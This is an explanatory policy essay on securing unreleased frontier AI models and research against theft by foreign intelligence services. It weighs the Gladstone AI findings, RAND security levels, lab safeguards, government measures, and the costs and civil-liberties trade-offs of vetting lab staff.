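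Some of the most valuable AI models have not been released to the public. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an article on the national security website The Cipher Brief, argues that the theft of these models is the real danger to the United States and that companies cannot protect them alone.

The best argument for joint safeguards is that the government and AI companies each have information the other lacks. A lab can see that a researcher has copied an unusual number of files but has no way to know that the researcher's new friend works for the MSS, while the FBI may know about the friend but not the files.

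### What Gladstone AI found

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators.

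A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born and that a "pretty high portion" of staff were Chinese nationals. Current and former researchers generally believed that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out unnoticed. He said security staff and managers knew about the flaws for months without fixing them. Harris and Harris had been receiving updates on secret training runs since 2020, when they were independent researchers.

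The evidence of spying is weaker than the evidence of lax security. The former OpenAI researcher described systems he knew first-hand, but the claim that spies have penetrated the labs rests largely on the judgement of unnamed officials, who mention non-public cases without giving details that anyone could check. Harris and Harris advise assuming that Beijing knows every algorithmic secret of every US lab, which may be prudent for planning but is not evidence that a theft occurred.

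A former national security executive told interviewers about a power cut that took a Berkeley dormitory offline. Chinese students there supposedly panicked because they had to check in at set times and feared that relatives would lose medicine or travel permits if they did not. The story had passed from the dormitory's resident assistant to a counter-intelligence office and then to the executive. Evidence of coercion is otherwise scarce, so the story would be important if somebody could confirm it. The published version gives no date and identifies no student who suffered for missing a check-in.

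The published text contains redactions of random length, so readers cannot tell how much evidence is missing. The people who agreed to talk may also have been unusually worried about security, and a firm that sells security advice benefits when officials are concerned. OpenAI responded that the claims about it "appear outdated", according to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Greg Allen of CSIS, who had no part in the investigation, told Perrigo that Chinese services badly outmatch the labs' defenders. But his example was a criminal gang's hacking of Nvidia, which has little bearing on staff.

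According to several former defence and intelligence officers cited by Harris and Harris, the MSS targets ethnic Chinese "as a matter of highest-level national policy". This is the claim with the largest consequences for employees. Peter Mattis, working from known cases, thought opportunity explained the pattern better, and an anonymous assertion is not enough to overturn his view. The Gladstone findings are good reason to think that lab security was poor in early 2025, but they are a bad basis for deciding which employees to distrust.

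### RAND's security levels

The usual standard for judging a lab's defences is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues wrote for RAND, a US research institute. It defines five levels of security, each based on the attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
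| 4 | Leading state services in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state services, in operations they treat as a top priority |

Harris and Harris think a lab close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task, would need level 5 security. A former Mossad cyber operative told them that reaching it would be "really hard". They list measures from the RAND study, including storing weights on a completely isolated network, routinely inspecting devices and disabling most communication in the hardware itself.

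No official standard has replaced these levels, but the government has begun to add to them. The standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on protecting AI data centres and took comments until 25 September 2026. The final version could become part of federal purchasing rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) identifies seven parts of the 2026 defence act that could speed up work on AI security. One section of that law, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insider threats among other risks. The framework can apply to a lab only through defence contracts.

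These safeguards protect machines better than knowledge. A lab could store its weights at level 5 and still lose a training method because an employee described it in casual conversation. Five kinds of control deal with employees directly, and each has an obvious gap.

| Control | What it does | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Limits weights and sensitive documents to those whose work needs them | Someone with a real need |
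| Two-person approval | Requires a colleague's consent before anyone moves weights | A colleague who approves everything |
| Logging | Records who opened or copied what | Memory, and logs that nobody reads |
| Background checks | Look for false identities and undeclared jobs or contacts | Someone whom a service recruits later |
| Separating projects | Keeps each team's methods from the others | Senior staff, and gossip |

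Two-person approval is probably the most worthwhile safeguard for model weights, because few employees have an honest reason to move a whole model. It works only if colleagues are willing to refuse each other. Linwei Ding's intern swiped his badge when he asked her to, and a busy engineer might approve a transfer just as readily. Background checks can also catch many false identities without asking anybody about their ancestry. According to a December 2026 headline on the technology news site Nextgov, suspected North Korean operatives made nearly 3,900 attempts to get jobs at Amazon.

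### What the labs do and what the agencies share

When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security measures. They included two-person authorisation for access to the model's weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights. The standard behind these measures covered basic insider risk. It expressly excluded insiders working for a state and any employee who already had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights, although these are the people a foreign service would most want to recruit.

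Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones for more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI told Perrigo that a committee of its board oversees a "rigorous security program". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also begun limiting knowledge of some projects to small groups of approved staff. None of these accounts includes the figures an outsider would need to judge the controls, such as how many employees can access the model weights or how often a second approver refuses.

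The agencies' most visible help is the advice they publish. Any company could read the September advisory on distillation, the subject of Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), even without contacts in Washington. In October, the NSA and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing security incidents involving advanced AI (NSA, 2026).

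Warnings about particular people would have to be private. Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* that the NSA announced on 8 December that it was working with AI labs against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The quoted statement did not name the labs or describe what they receive, so the public cannot tell whether a lab would be warned about a personal contact, the kind of warning Jensen Huang says he never had.

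The NSA's AI security unit, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, also has a narrower mission than its name implies. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page describes the secure use of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. That description does not cover a lab that sells only to the public, although a presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers similar technical support to labs that want it.

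### From the Action Plan to the June memorandum

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the government and industry to work together to protect AI companies from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others", as Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* quotes it. The passage doesn't specify what the companies should do. The plan proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats, but Christopher Covino of IAPS, an AI policy research group, described it as serving critical infrastructure rather than the labs. The plan also encourages companies to release open-weight models (White House, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Anyone can download these models, so nobody needs to steal their weights, although the methods behind them may still be secret.

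The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) turned that passage into an instruction, giving the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, security research, better protection for data centres and help with vetting staff. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the FBI and ODNI are also to build closer relationships with frontier labs. The NSA's December statement suggests that some partnerships exist, but it does not show whether any of them covers vetting.

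Government help with vetting could do harm as well as good. An agency might check an applicant against secret records and tell the lab only that it had concerns. The lab could not weigh the evidence, and the applicant could not answer it. University administrators who received allegations from the NIH were in a similar position, and at least one dismissed a scientist on false evidence. A fair scheme would need an independent reviewer who could see the file and overrule the agency.

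### What became of the NSA playbook

Congress has mostly worked on guidance. On 11 June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" against technology theft. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill, according to FedScoop. The playbook would cover theft of model weights, cyber-espionage and insider threats, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. The Senate bill of the same name was still a proposal in January 2026.

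By then, Congress had passed a narrower version into law, keeping most of the playbook's idea but leaving out the part about personnel. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), enacted on 18 December 2025, directs the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The agency may work with companies "on a voluntary basis" and provide them with computing resources, but no company has to follow the guidance. The section concentrates on cyber-security and supply chains and does not mention insiders or vetting.

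### Three more demanding proposals

Feith wants a "government-industry security compact". The government would supply classified threat intelligence, help with vetting and investigations, and respond quickly to incidents. In return, labs would meet "serious standards" for privileged access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response. Start-ups would get graduated help once their technology became important enough to attract foreign intelligence services. Their founders would have a named contact and could choose to have security assessments. They would take on stronger duties only if they accepted classified information or sensitive contracts. The testimony does not specify who would write the standards for labs or what would happen to a lab that failed them.

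In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, proposes basing developers' security duties on the risk their models pose. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of the riskiest models would need government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff and continuous security training, and the government would treat their methods as state secrets. Arnold supports the Readiness Act as a first step but warns that its success would depend on the FBI's cooperation.

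Harris and Harris propose the most extensive safeguards, but for a possible national project to build superintelligence rather than for ordinary work at a chatbot company. Project staff would answer detailed questions about family and travel, accept monitoring of their communications, and hand over personal phones and laptops for review. The government would pay for security, regularly share threat intelligence, and create a faster clearance process that foreign researchers could also pass.

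*An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, would involve far more people. It calls for government, industry, universities and citizens to unite against Chinese espionage. It sensibly warns about discrimination and recommends public scrutiny of the whole strategy. But it describes students as conscripted into the contest "knowingly or not" and leaves others to work out the procedures. A citizen who believes that description and has no procedure to follow is quite likely to start watching Chinese students. A lab is better off with a few trained security staff whom employees trust.

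| Proposal | Government would give | Companies would owe | Vetting of staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Cooperation on security | Nothing specific | Not specified | Policy since 2025 |
| Section 6601 | NSA guidance, perhaps computing | Nothing | None | Law |
| June 2026 memorandum | Intelligence, exercises, research, technical support | Nothing unless they join | Help for willing companies | In force |
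| Feith | Classified intelligence, investigative and incident support | Security standards | With government support | Proposed |
| Arnold | Investment in security through partnerships | Audits and secrecy for high-risk models | Federal clearance for high-risk work | Proposed |
| Harris and Harris | Intelligence, and money for security | Close monitoring of staff | New clearance process | Proposed, for a national project |

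### What stronger security would cost

Nobody has published a credible estimate of what it would cost to secure a frontier lab against a determined state. Harris and Harris estimated that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and expected a national project to cost considerably more per year. Most of that money would go on chips, buildings and power, and Harris and Harris do not give a separate figure for security. Some fixes are cheap. A special forces operator told them that simple add-ons could block the easiest versions of an attack that might close a $2 billion data centre for six months. But rebuilding a supply chain that depends on Chinese parts would take years.

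No one has estimated how much controls on staff would slow research. Every request for access takes time, and separate teams may repeat each other's mistakes because they cannot share what they learn. Harris and Harris accept that their proposed measures would slow work and frustrate researchers, and want the government to help pay for tools that make secure work less awkward.

Clearances would add delay. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that the Top Secret clearance process is too slow and misses a lot. It can overlook a criminal record from another county, and it makes little use of foreign-language sources. The suggested improvements include searching data that advertisers collect from phones, which would make the checks more intrusive.

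The effect on foreign staff could be larger than any of these. If more than half of a lab's researchers were born abroad, limiting sensitive work to US citizens would exclude a large part of the team, though less than half if many have naturalised. Harris and Harris want to expand Limited Access Authorization, a programme that helps national laboratories employ foreigners, and they want an executive order allowing labs to dismiss people based on background checks. They admit a project would have to decide what to do with good researchers who fail, but part of their answer is redacted in the published text. No one has estimated how many researchers would refuse such checks and work elsewhere.

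Secrecy also hinders science. If the government classified training methods, as Arnold suggests for the riskiest models, outside researchers could not test them for faults or build on them. A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 suggests how this might begin. AI-driven discoveries had raised doubts about widely used encryption, and the NSA reportedly feared that China would steal the work. In the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), Reuters described reports that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on such research and that labs had paused theirs under its pressure. The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". According to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026), the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work.

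That episode would be easier to judge if the agency advising the labs had no other interest in their work. The NSA protects American communications, breaks foreign ones and wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its deputy director did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give agencies a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rightly requires protection against insider risk when they do, because every official with access is another person whom a foreign service could recruit.

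### Whether voluntary cooperation is enough

Arnold calls it "a recipe for failure" to ask commercial companies to defend themselves against a state. A lab bears the full expense and delay of its own security, while the whole country shares the damage from a theft. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris his guess was that the company's leaders expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, but he stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

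Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that it is already under way, and that labs have strong reasons of their own to keep rivals from copying their models. The June order also rules out using its testing framework to create a compulsory licence for new models. Voluntary cooperation should work well for threat warnings, which require little from a lab and may prevent large losses, but it is much less likely to produce expensive controls that competitors can skip. A reasonable compromise would make a few of those controls, such as two-person approval for moving weights, a condition of receiving classified intelligence or federal contracts. The conditions would not apply to labs that wanted neither, so Congress would have to legislate to cover them all.

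### Whether tight security would forfeit the lead

Harris and Harris concede that falling behind China through excessive security would be as bad as falling behind through theft. Whether strict controls are worth having depends partly on how likely theft is and how much the controls slow research. Suppose, hypothetically, that a US lab is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, that a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and that strict controls would prevent every theft but slow research by 10%. Over a year, the controls would shorten the lab's lead by 1.2 months, so they would be worth having if the chance of a theft that year without them were above 13%. If they slowed research by 30%, the chance would have to be above 40%.

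A severe slowdown is therefore worth tolerating only if Gladstone is right that every lab is already leaking and the controls really stop the leaks. Real controls would stop only some thefts, so the case for heavy ones is weaker than the example implies. But it is usually possible to adopt some controls without the others. Very few people need to copy a full set of weights, so strict rules for that would barely slow anyone else. Restricting conversation between researchers would slow almost everyone and be very hard to enforce.

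### Power over the labs and over their staff

A close partnership would also give the government more power over the companies. The June memorandum that offers labs help also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. A lab that wanted to limit military uses of its model could therefore lose its contracts while relying on the same government for warnings about spies. Agencies can grant waivers for sharing threat intelligence, but each lasts at most a year.

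The government also depends on AI companies. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, points out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that the government cannot replicate the technology or easily stop using it. If only a few large labs had classified briefings and cleared staff, they would become even harder to replace. Feith's offer of help to start-ups would reduce the large labs' advantage.

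Harris and Harris answer the worry about concentrated power by arguing that superintelligence would be worse under the Chinese Communist Party, which no court or legislature could restrain. Even if they are right, this comparison does not help anyone choose between a well-supervised American partnership and a badly supervised one. They do recommend strong oversight, and most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project from day to day.

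Two limits would make a compact safer without weakening its defences. Congress could forbid agencies from withholding a warning about a spy because of a dispute over contracts or the permitted uses of a model. It could also require them to publish how many lab employees they vet, how many fail, and how many of those who fail are foreign-born or win an appeal. A lab's staff could then see whether the checks were finding people with undeclared ties to a foreign intelligence service or mostly people with relatives in China.
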